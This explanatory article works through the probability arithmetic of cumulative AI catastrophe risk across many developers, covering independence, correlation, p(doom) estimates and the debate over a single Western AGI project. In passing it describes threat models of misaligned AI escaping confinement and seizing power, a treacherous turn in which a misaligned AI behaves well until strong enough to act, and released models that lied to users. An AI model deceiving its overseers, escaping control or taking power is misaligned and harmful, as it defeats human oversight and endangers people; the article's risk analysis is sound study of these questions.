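# Cumulative catastrophe risk from many AI attempts and the assumption that they are independent

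## The formula for repeated risks

Cumulative risk is the probability that something goes wrong at least once over a series of occasions, each with a small chance of it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the occasions are projects in which companies or governments build and release very capable models, and the risk is of a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A risk that looks tolerable for one project can become large when many projects each take it. A short formula gives the cumulative risk, provided the conditions for using it hold.

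A developer is an organisation that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A base model is a model after its first large-scale training on text, before anyone adapts it for use. Many products can be built from one base model. Post-training is the later training, including safety training, that shapes the base model's behaviour. Deployment means putting a model to use, either within the developer or for the public. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

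An attempt is one occasion on which an AI project or deployment could cause a catastrophe. The letter n stands for the number of attempts, and p for the per-attempt risk, the probability that a single attempt ends in catastrophe.

### From one developer to ten

Suppose a developer is about to build and deploy a very capable system, and the chance that this ends in catastrophe is an illustrative 5%. Now suppose ten developers do this, each with a 5% risk. What is the chance of at least one catastrophe?

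The cumulative risk is the probability that at least one attempt fails, which is 1 minus the probability that they all go well. One attempt goes well with probability 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the attempts are independent, two attempts both go well with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and three all go well with probability of about 0.857. Each further attempt multiplies this probability by 0.95, so ten attempts all go well with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.599. The cumulative risk over ten attempts is therefore about 1 − 0.599 = 0.401, or 40.1%.

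With letters in place of numbers, each attempt goes well with probability 1 − p, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Per-attempt risk (p) | Attempts (n) | p times n | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 20 | 100% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

Each attempt adds less to the cumulative risk than the one before. At 5% per attempt, the first developer adds five percentage points and the tenth adds a little over three, because a tenth failure only changes the outcome if the other nine attempts avoided catastrophe. The cumulative risk passes one half at the fourteenth attempt.

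### The shortcut and where it breaks down

Multiplying p by n, a common shortcut, is a good approximation only when the total is small. For ten attempts at 1%, the shortcut gives 10% and the formula gives 9.6%. For ten attempts at 5%, the shortcut gives 50% and the formula gives 40%. For twenty-one attempts at 5%, the shortcut gives 105%, which is impossible for a probability.

The error comes from double counting. If two attempts each have a 5% chance of failure and the pair is run 400 times, the first fails in 20 runs, the second fails in 20, and both fail in one. Adding 20 and 20 counts that run twice, so only 39 runs have a failure. That is 9.75%, compared with the shortcut's 10%. The overlap grows with more attempts or higher risks. The error is roughly half the square of np, so the shortcut is accurate to within about half a percentage point when np is 10% but poor when np is 50%.

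The product np is exactly the expected number of failures. Twenty attempts at 5% produce one failure on average, but about 36% of such series have none, 38% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The cumulative risk is therefore only 64%, even though the average is one catastrophe per series. The cumulative risk can never exceed np, even if the attempts are not independent, so np is also useful as an upper bound.

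### Developers with different risks

Real developers will not all carry the same risk. If the first has risk p₁, the second p₂ and so on, the same reasoning gives

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose that five of the ten developers carry a risk of 1%, four carry 5%, and one careless developer carries 25%. The average is still 5%, and the cumulative risk is 41.9%, slightly more than the 40.1% when all ten carry 5%. If one of the ten equal developers stops, the cumulative risk falls from 40.1% to 37.0%. If the careless developer stops, it falls from 41.9% to 22.5%. An average per-attempt risk is therefore enough to estimate the total roughly, but it doesn't show which developers contribute most to it.

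### What has to be true

The formula is algebraically correct, but it applies to the question about ten developers only under four conditions.

- The attempts are independent, which means that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another. Without this nobody may multiply the 0.95s together. Ten developers who all relied on one flawed safety method, for instance, would tend to fail or succeed together.
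- The per-attempt risk does not change. The version for unequal risks relaxes this, and the effect can be large. Let the first attempt carry 5%, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The cumulative risk then never rises above 9.7%, however many attempts follow. Risk piles up towards 100% only if the per-attempt risk stays up or falls slowly.
- Somebody knows n. If there may be five attempts or fifteen, with equal probability, the cumulative risk at 5% each is 38.1%, slightly below the 40.1% for a certain ten. A bigger difficulty is deciding what to count, since one developer may deploy many models, and one model many times.
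- One failure is enough. If catastrophe came only when several attempts failed, or all of them, a different formula would apply.

Breaking the second condition can also break the first. If a near miss in the third attempt makes the fourth developer more careful, the risk has changed because of an earlier outcome, and the attempts are no longer independent.

### C. P. Snow's forecast of 1960

People reasoned this way about nuclear weapons long before AI. The best-known case is a speech by C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official. He gave it to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York on 27 December 1960, according to the quotation collection WIST (under *Snow, C. P.*), and the journal *Science* reprinted it a month later.

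The Federation of American Scientists ran excerpts from Snow's speech in its January 1961 newsletter. Snow said scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up. The cause might be accident, folly or madness, but he thought the motive didn't matter. He predicted that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and added, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of these bombs are going off."

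Later retellings of Snow's forecast sometimes leave out its condition. Snow said that either governments would accept a restriction on nuclear armaments, starting with an agreement to stop tests, or the arms race would speed up, other countries would join it, and the explosions would follow. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist Mueller (2010) argues that fear of the bomb is excessive, and he describes the forecast twice. In the preface, he writes that a "distinguished pundit" in 1960 called it a certainty that several weapons would go off within ten years, without mentioning the condition. He includes it in a later chapter.

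The ten years passed and no bomb went off in anger or by accident. Snow could have made only a weak case that his condition had been met. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing into the 1980s.

Snow was also wrong about the number of countries. China had the bomb by 1964, within his six years, but the several others he expected did not, with the possible exception of Israel, which has never declared an arsenal. Forecasters of the period often overestimated how many countries would get the bomb. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* notes that John F. Kennedy spoke of perhaps ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear countries by 1964, and that dozens of technically capable countries considered the weapons but very few acquired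 them. Snow's forecast failed partly because his n was too large.

Snow also called an explosion a certainty, but with a finite number of attempts and a per-attempt risk below 100%, the formula never reaches 100%. If each year counts as one attempt, the risk would have to be about 37% a year for the chance of an explosion within ten years to be 99%. At 5% a year, the ten-year chance is 40.1%, so a decade without an explosion is more likely. Snow's political argument depended on certainty, because he told the scientists that a sane man choosing between a risk and a certainty does not hesitate. But the choice was between two risks, and he did not state the size of either.

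The quiet 1960s are therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 37%, since they would have had only a 1% chance of happening at that rate. They are very weak evidence against 5%, which would have given them a 60% chance. They are not evidence against the formula, which only calculates a total from p and n, whether or not the estimate of p is good.

### What a longer quiet record can tell

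Mueller writes that the world has lived with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons for two-thirds of a century, and that the idea that they must eventually go off should be reexamined. He adds in a note that doomsayers do best to predict disasters five to ten years ahead, which is soon enough to frighten people but far enough away that they will forget the prediction.

The longer record supports a stronger conclusion than Snow's decade did. *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be?*, from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, argues that 64 years without nuclear use justify projecting the record at most 21 years into the future at 95% confidence. Running the formula backwards gives the same number. A yearly risk of roughly 4.6%, or about one nuclear use every 21 years, would produce 64 years without nuclear use only one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out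 higher risks but not lower ones. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to 14 years.

This is a statement about the limits of the evidence, not a forecast of war in 21 years. A yearly risk of 5% is hard to reconcile with the record, since it would have given 64 years without nuclear war a chance of only about 4%. A yearly risk of 1% fits easily, with a chance of 53%, but even that is a substantial risk over a lifetime. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered three routes to nuclear war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates) and put the expected probability of such a war over the preceding sixty-six years above 50%. A constant risk of just over 1% a year would give that total. Lundgren used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a starting estimate in the light of evidence, so the result depends partly on the starting estimate, and a much lower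 one would give a lower result.

The 64 years of peace cannot settle which of them is right. That peace would have been nearly certain if the true risk were one in ten thousand a year, and slightly more likely than not if it were 1%. A ratio of less than two to one is weak evidence for choosing between risks a hundredfold apart. Going further requires arguments about how governments and weapons behave. Mueller argues that the major powers had learned enough from the Second World War to avoid another, with or without the bomb, and his case for a low p depends on that historical claim.

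## The argument that more AI projects mean more total risk

Researchers can estimate p for nuclear weapons from decades without a catastrophe. Very capable AI has no comparable record, so the argument about its developers puts rough guesses at p into the formula. The argument has five premises.

1. Each project to build very capable AI carries a real chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system.
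2. One such system is enough for a catastrophe.
3. The projects are independent enough that success in one does not guarantee success in the others.
4. More projects mean more attempts.
5. The per-attempt risk does not fall quickly to zero.

If all five hold, cumulative risk rises with the number of projects, so two developers are safer than ten. The argument is therefore relevant to whether governments should let several companies build the most capable systems or merge their efforts into one project.

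### Drawing from an urn

The clearest statement of the argument came in reply to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The essay discusses merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Davidson and Hadshar thought it very unclear whether a merger would be good, but their best guess was that it would do net harm because it would concentrate too much power in one organisation.

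The essay was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, where Aaron Scher commented that it had left out an important argument. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, whose proportions depend partly on how good alignment research is. In this analogy, each further project is another draw. Scher called the draws "somewhat independent" and concluded that people should take a risk of, for example, 5% as few times as they have to.

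He treated this as separate from racing, which the essay had covered. Developers who race may cut corners on safety, which raises p, and may build more systems for fear of losing, which raises n. He argued that even without racing, more projects mean more draws. He wanted one controlled process that inspects each system, uses the aligned ones for alignment research, and draws again only when the odds have improved.

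Scher applied the same arithmetic to theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the AI from a single project, three projects with separate security give them three tries. Even if their chance drops to 33% per project because they must split their effort, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance per project dropped to about 21%. Davidson and Hadshar had already given a reason to doubt the 50% figure, because a merged project would be a more tempting target and might provoke heavier and earlier attacks.

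### How the unilateralist's curse differs

The urn argument resembles an older one, and Scher explained the difference. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can launch an initiative, and its value is the same whoever launches it. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, cooling the planet.

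In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the initiative plus a random error. If the true value is negative, p is the probability that an agent's error is large enough to make the estimate positive. The probability that at least one of N agents makes this mistake follows the formula for cumulative risk. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

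In this model, p is the chance of a mistaken judgement, whereas in the urn argument it is the chance of a catastrophe. Agents can avoid the curse through better judgement, either by pooling what they know or by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, that threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. But even if ten developers agreed perfectly about the risk each one poses, the total risk would still grow with every attempt.

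The two problems can occur together. The developers who go ahead are probably those who think the danger is smallest, and some of them will be wrong. The average p among actual attempts may therefore be higher than the average among all developers who could have made one.

### From 5.25% for one project to 25% for all of them

Another post on LessWrong puts numbers on the argument. Its author holds that an AGI project ends in catastrophe only if four things happen, and gives each a probability for the first project, assuming that the ones before it have happened:

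- The AI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to seize power if it were misaligned (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%).
- It gains access to real-world resources or escapes confinement (75%).
- It is powerful enough to take over, alone or with other AI systems (80%).

These probabilities multiply to 5.25%. The author also tried much more pessimistic ones (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%), which give about 45%, so even then the first project would probably avoid catastrophe. But avoiding catastrophe also requires every later system to fail at least one of the four conditions. The author expects people to build a very large number of these systems and puts the overall risk at about 25%.

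If each attempt carries a 5.25% risk of catastrophe, about 5.3 independent attempts would bring the total risk to 25%, and twenty would bring it to 66%. The author has therefore already applied a large discount, and the post contains two reasons for doing so. Outcomes are "highly correlated", and later projects should be safer because developers will get better at alignment and monitoring and will have aligned AIs to help them.

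We can't tell from the 25% how much each reason contributes. An endless series of independent attempts would total 25% if each were 18.5% less risky than the one before. It could also be that the risk of each attempt stayed at 5.25% and correlation alone kept the total at 25%. Discounting the 25% further for correlation would count correlation twice.

On these numbers, about four-fifths of the total risk comes from projects after the first. The author concludes that researchers need alignment methods that still work on more powerful systems, and that governments should limit how many groups can build such systems.

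### What the published figures for p measure

Most published figures are guesses at p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20%, but added that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thought the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

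*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds a 20% estimate from Yoshua Bengio, a third pioneer. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

P(doom) estimates are guesses at the total risk from all developers over many years, so using them as per-attempt risks in the formula counts the later attempts twice. Ten attempts at 20% each would give a total of 89%, which is not what someone with a p(doom) of 20% believes. A total of 20% over ten independent attempts implies a risk of only about 2.2% per attempt, and totals of 10% to 25% imply roughly 1% to 3%. Definitions of doom also differ, since some people count only extinction and others include a loss of human control.

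Scenario models come closer to giving a risk per developer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, three companies race for 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the best human scientists in every field. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and also reports 25%. If the three companies contribute equally and independently, those totals imply risks of 37% and 9% per company. Gan presents the inputs as parts of a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

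A sceptic can reply that p might be close to zero. Davidson wrote in the exchange with Scher that there was almost no evidence that AI systems seek power by default. By September 2026 Axios could cite AI agents that had acted autonomously and maliciously, though the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. Even if p is small, the total risk can be high when n is large. At 0.1% each, 200 independent attempts carry an 18% risk. The argument fails only if p is so small that the total risk stays low for any plausible n, and none of these sources has evidence of that.

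### One bad project against one good one

Scher assumed that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because he thinks destroying is easier than defending. In his view, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much. The essay disputes this premise.

Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so going from one project to two or three is not obviously bad. She worried more about one misaligned system with no rivals than about misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible project might save the rest. It could find an alignment method that works on more powerful systems and share it, produce convincing experiments showing that standard training leads to power-seeking AI, or work out safety practices that are practical for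 others to copy.

Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expected the five to be safer. That is true if one good project is enough for safety, because the two successes protect everyone. But if one bad project is enough for catastrophe, the five are more dangerous. Three of them have not solved alignment, so catastrophe is certain, compared with a 60% chance for the single project.

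Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 20% chance of finding a fix that every other project adopts in time, and a 75% chance of doing neither. The overall risk is then 5% with one project, rises to 9.3% with four, and falls back to 5.1% with ten. Without the fix, the risk with ten projects would be 40.1%. The 20% is invented, but with any chance of a fix, adding projects eventually reduces the risk, provided that the others adopt the fix in time.

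Scher doubted that they would. He gave Davidson's three actions chances of 75%, 30% and 20% of meaningfully changing the risk if a developer succeeded at them. But he argued that sharing an alignment method means giving competitors valuable secrets, and he had seen no race among companies to be the safest. Davidson thought that one good project probably outweighs one bad one now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

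By the time they returned to the subject, several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and customers had used them anyway. Both had become somewhat less confident that customers would push companies towards safety. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. For numbers above two, his position is close to Scher's.

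### How independent the projects have to be

Developers use similar training methods and data, so they could make the same mistakes. If ten projects with a 5% risk each always succeeded or failed together, the cumulative risk would be 5%, the same as for one. This is the most serious objection to the formula's numbers, and its force depends on how similar the models and their failures are.

The objection does not reverse the argument, however. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the cumulative risk is at least that of the riskiest single attempt, and adding an attempt cannot reduce it if the others stay the same. For ten projects at 5% each, positive correlation puts the cumulative risk between 5% and 40.1%. Scher calls the attempts "somewhat independent," which implies only that the cumulative risk is well above 5%.

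### Counting the attempts

Few developers are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the computing power of five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The six leading Chinese firms in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* bring the total to eleven.

The number of attempts, n, is much larger if each model counts as one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

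The table gives the cumulative risk if all the attempts are independent.

| What counts as an attempt | n | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| The same, with six Chinese firms | 11 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 43.1% |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | 30 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

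The last row almost certainly overstates the danger, because by 2030 many models above 10^26 FLOP will be far behind the most capable ones. Epoch AI's projections for models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run are much lower, at 3, 11 or 56 a year by 2030 depending on the scenario. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 and that fewer organisations now account for the most advanced systems.

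The count would be higher if Epoch AI included models that companies never reveal and counted the models that developers make from a base model by post-training separately. Risk also depends on how long each model is in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard, a chance of catastrophe per month, because a model has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a probability of about 11% over a year, so one model in use for a year can carry more risk than ten models each in use for a week.

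Fewer projects may not mean fewer attempts. A merged project with everyone's computers could train as many models as the separate companies would have, and Davidson and Hadshar noted that its teams might race one another. Scher replied that a single decision process can stop further attempts, while separate companies have no coordinated way to do so. But a government could also require several companies to pass a safety check before each new training run. Davidson counted that as several projects, while Scher thought strict enough rules amounted to centralisation, so they disagreed partly about what counts as centralisation.

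Gan's model suggests that pace may matter more than the number of developers. It gives a catastrophe probability of 53% for two racing labs, 75% for three and 81% for four. The whole increase comes from each lab racing harder, because Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research pace. When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed hazard of its own, the total risk still rises from one lab to five, even though each lab may slow down. With three labs, a common limit on research pace cuts the probability from 75% to 6% without closing or merging any of them. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the prize for winning and how fast safety research pays off.

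### Whether later attempts get safer

The cumulative risk stays low if the per-attempt risk falls fast enough. It might fall that fast if developers learn from each success and aligned AIs help to align the next ones.

Capability is rising at the same time, and more capable systems are more dangerous if they are misaligned. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, when progress is fastest. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the racing risk in that model from 75% to 53.6%.

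Newcomers also have to learn what earlier projects learned. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued that the risk from transformative AI ends only when the group controlling it has good intentions, remains stable, succeeds at alignment and can keep out people who would misuse it. Casper expected keeping them out to be hard, because rival groups tend to make similar breakthroughs at almost the same time. For example, five groups released image or video generators between April and November 2022.

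Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If other dangerous capabilities spread as quickly, a careful developer has about half a year to make its safety methods standard before groups that have never used those methods have equally capable systems.

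## What independence means and how attempts can depend on one another

The 40.1% total for ten developers assumes that their attempts are independent in the strict statistical sense. If the attempts depend on one another, the cumulative risk can be lower or higher.

### The definition

Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

where P stands for "the probability of". Suppose A is a catastrophe in the first attempt and B a catastrophe in the second, each with a probability of 5%. The attempts are independent only if both end in catastrophe with a probability of exactly 0.25%.

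Random's *Independence*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, gives an equivalent test for events with nonzero probability, under which A and B are independent exactly when learning that A has happened doesn't change the probability of B. The chapter also proves that if A and B are independent, so are their opposites, "not A" and "not B". The cumulative formula relies on this result because it multiplies the probabilities that attempts go well.

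Correlation, written ρ, measures how far two attempts are from independence. If both carry the same risk p,

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation between the outcomes of two attempts is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. It is negative if a failure in one makes a failure in the other less likely.

### What people mistake for independence

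Developers who never communicate can still make dependent attempts, such as when two of them take the same flawed safety method from one published paper. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they ask for two independent ways of documenting an attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that the two may not be entirely independent unless analysts fully understand the sources of uncertainty. Unrecognised assumptions, for example, could cause errors in both.

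Attempts can also be independent for someone who knows their common cause and dependent for everyone else. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are independent for a person who knows which coin it is. A person who doesn't know should give the first toss a 50% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, that person should raise the chance for the next toss to about 90%, because the earlier tosses, though they don't affect the next one, show that the coin is almost certainly the 90% one.

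*Random* shows that the chance of getting the same outcome repeatedly depends on whether its cause stays fixed. A box holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, so a toss of a randomly chosen coin has a 75% chance of heads. If someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times, the chance of ten heads is just over 50%, because half the time it is the two-headed coin. If they put the coin back and draw again before every toss, the tosses are independent and the chance is 5.6%. AI projects resemble the first case if one fixed fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, sets the risk for all of them.

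Even if every pair of attempts is independent, the full set may not be. For example, when you roll two dice, any two of these three events are independent: the first die shows 3, the second shows 4, and the total is 7. But the first two together guarantee the third, so all three happen one time in 36, whereas full independence would require one in 216. A set of events is independent only if the multiplication rule holds for every group of two or more events within it. For ten attempts, that makes 1,013 conditions, of which only 45 concern pairs.

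Suppose ten attempts have a 47.5% chance of exactly one failure, with each attempt equally likely to be the one that fails, and a 0.25% chance that all ten fail, and that otherwise none fail. Each attempt then has a 5% risk of failure, and any two attempts are independent of each other. But the cumulative risk is 47.75%, compared with 40.1% if all ten were fully independent. The chance that all ten fail is one in 400, compared with about one in ten trillion under full independence.

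### One attempt affecting another

When cards are dealt from a full deck, each card changes the probabilities for the next. The first card has a one in 13 chance of being a queen. If it is, the chance that the second is also a queen falls to one in 17, because only three of the remaining 51 cards are queens.

This kind of dependence raises the cumulative risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a saboteur joins one of ten developers, each equally likely to be the victim, and causes a catastrophe there. Each developer's risk is 5%, but the cumulative risk is 50%. This is the upper limit, n times p, because at most one developer can have a catastrophe.

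The outcome of one attempt can also make the same outcome more likely in another. A misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its goals, and an aligned one could make the next attempt safer.

A catastrophe might also end the series. If a failed first attempt leaves nobody able to make a second, the two can't both fail, so they are dependent by definition. The formula still holds if p means the risk of an attempt given that all the earlier ones went well. The probability that the whole series goes well is always the product of each attempt's probability of going well, given that the earlier ones did. The simple formula gives the wrong answer when the risk defined this way changes from one attempt to the next.

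### A shared physical or design cause

Attempts can fail together because the same thing affects all of them. *Random* describes a system of three components that are under low stress half the time, medium stress 30% of the time and high stress 20% of the time. Each component has a 10% chance of failing under low stress, 20% under medium stress and 30% under high stress. The components are independent at any given stress level, but they all face the same level.

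In one example, three components share a possible cause of failure, and each fails 17% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, there would be a 42.8% chance that at least one fails and a 0.49% chance that all three fail. With the shared cause, the chances are 41.3% and 0.83%. In AI, the shared cause might be a training technique with a hidden flaw, a fault in widely used software, or a single base model used in many products. Developers can weaken this kind of dependence by using different techniques or software.

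### Shared uncertainty about how hard alignment is

Ten developers with different software, staff and methods would still be trying to solve the same problem, and nobody knows how hard it is. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that experts' estimates of the danger are often best guesses. A 5% guess at p may be an average over very different possibilities.

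Suppose there is a 90% probability that alignment is easy, in which case each attempt carries a risk of 0.5%, and a 10% probability that it is hard, in which case each attempt carries a risk of 45.5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 45.5% = 5%, the same per-attempt risk as before. Suppose also that the attempts are independent given the difficulty.

If alignment is easy, all ten attempts go well with probability 0.995^10, or about 95.1%. If it is hard, they all go well with probability 0.545^10, or about 0.2%. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 85.6%. The cumulative risk is therefore 14.4%, compared with 40.1% if the attempts were independent.

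About 10 of those 14.4 percentage points come from the hard world, where at least one of the ten attempts almost always ends in catastrophe. The other 4.4 come from the easy world, where the small risk of each attempt adds up.

If all ten attempts go ahead whatever happens, the expected number of failures is 0.5 in both calculations. When the attempts are independent, a series with at least one failure has 1.25 failures on average, compared with about 3.5 in the example with two worlds, where failures cluster. In that example, learning that one attempt failed raises the probability of the hard world from 10% to 91%, and the risk of any other attempt from 5% to 41%. The correlation between two attempts is about 0.38.

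| Number of attempts | Cumulative risk if independent at 5% | Cumulative risk with an easy or hard world | Risk of the last attempt if all earlier ones went well (easy or hard world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 45.5% | 0.5% |

### The general formula

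Let Θ (theta) stand for the unknown risk that all the attempts share. Then

P(no failure) = E[(1 − Θ)^n],

where E means the average over the possible values of Θ, each weighted by its probability. The cumulative risk is 1 minus this average. If Θ is certain to equal p, the formula becomes the familiar (1 − p)^n.

If Θ is uncertain and there is more than one attempt, the probability of no failure is higher than it would be for independent attempts with the same average risk. Suppose the risk is either 0% or 10%, with equal probability. At the average risk of 5%, ten independent attempts all go well 59.9% of the time. At 0% they always do, a gain of 40 points, and at 10% they do 34.9% of the time, a loss of 25 points. The average of those two outcomes is 67.4%, compared with 59.9% at a known risk of 5%. The gain is larger than the loss because each extra point of risk lowers the probability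 of no failure by less than the one before, as the series is more likely to have failed anyway.

A curve of this shape is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex curve is never below its value at the average point. For two attempts, the gap between these two values is exactly the variance of Θ, which measures how widely Θ's possible values are spread.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the possibilities are. Every row in this table has an average risk of 5% per attempt.

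| Possible values of the shared risk | Correlation (ρ) | Cumulative risk over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | 0 | 40.1% |
| 2.5% or 7.5%, equally likely | 0.01 | 38.3% |
| 0% or 10%, equally likely | 0.05 | 32.6% |
| 0.5% (90% likely) or 45.5% (10% likely) | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| 0% (95% likely) or 100% (5% likely) | 1 | 5.0% |

The simple formula is a good approximation for someone unsure whether p is 2.5% or 7.5%, but not for someone who thinks alignment might be either trivial or nearly impossible.

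The formula applies more widely than the story about easy and hard worlds suggests. Trials are exchangeable if the probability of a pattern of results depends on how many failures it contains and not on their order. De Finetti (1937) explained in *La prévision* that anyone who regards an endless sequence of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown Θ. He did not think objective probabilities existed, and on his view Θ need not be a physical property of AI projects for the formula to hold.

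The theorem does not cover attempts that grow more dangerous as systems become more capable, because their order matters. It also does not cover the saboteur who can join only one of ten developers. Those attempts are exchangeable, but nobody could extend the series indefinitely while keeping the same risk for each developer and never having more than one failure. An unknown shared risk can't produce negative correlation, so it can only lower the cumulative risk relative to independence.

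### What a survived attempt shows

If the first attempt goes well, the hard world becomes less probable, because the chance of a good outcome was 99.5% in the easy world and 54.5% in the hard one. Before the attempt, the probability of a hard world and a good outcome was 0.1 × 54.5% = 5.45%, and the probability of an easy world and a good outcome was 0.9 × 99.5% = 89.55%, for a total of 95%. The probability of the hard world therefore falls from 10% to 5.45 / 95, or about 5.7%. The risk of the second attempt is then 0.943 × 0.5% + 0.057 × 45.5%, or about 3.1%.

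Only the estimate has changed. No developer has learned anything about building safer systems, and if the world is hard, the second attempt still carries a 45.5% risk.

Reliability engineers know the same pattern from mixed batches of parts, whose overall failure rate falls over time even if each part's failure rate is constant. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) explains this apparent paradox by showing that the proportion of strong parts rises as weak ones fail. Alignment differs because it has only one true level of difficulty, so a run of good outcomes changes only how probable each possible level looks.

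The 14.4% already includes the falling risk. Multiplying the chance that the first attempt goes well (95%) by the chance that the second does, given that the first did (96.9%), and so on gives the same 85.6% chance as before that all the attempts go well. Reducing the total again because each success makes the next attempt look safer would count the effect twice. Improvements in safety methods would be a separate reason to lower the total.

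Survival is also weaker evidence if the early systems were too weak to do much harm. If the first attempt carried a risk of only 5% even in the hard world, its success would lower the probability of the hard world only from 10% to 9.6%, and a stronger second system would carry a risk of 4.8% instead of 3.1%. Early successes would be similarly uninformative if a misaligned AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to act, a pattern known as a treacherous turn.

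### Whether uncertainty about p compounds

The LessWrong post *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying* withdraws its writer's earlier claim that if running an AI system called SketchyBot for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of about 95%. The calculation treats each of the 60 months as an independent attempt.

The writer now thought the 5% risk would compound only if it came entirely from aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness that no further knowledge would remove. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about how the world works, would not compound. If there is a 95% chance that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world at once, the risk stays at 5% however long it runs.

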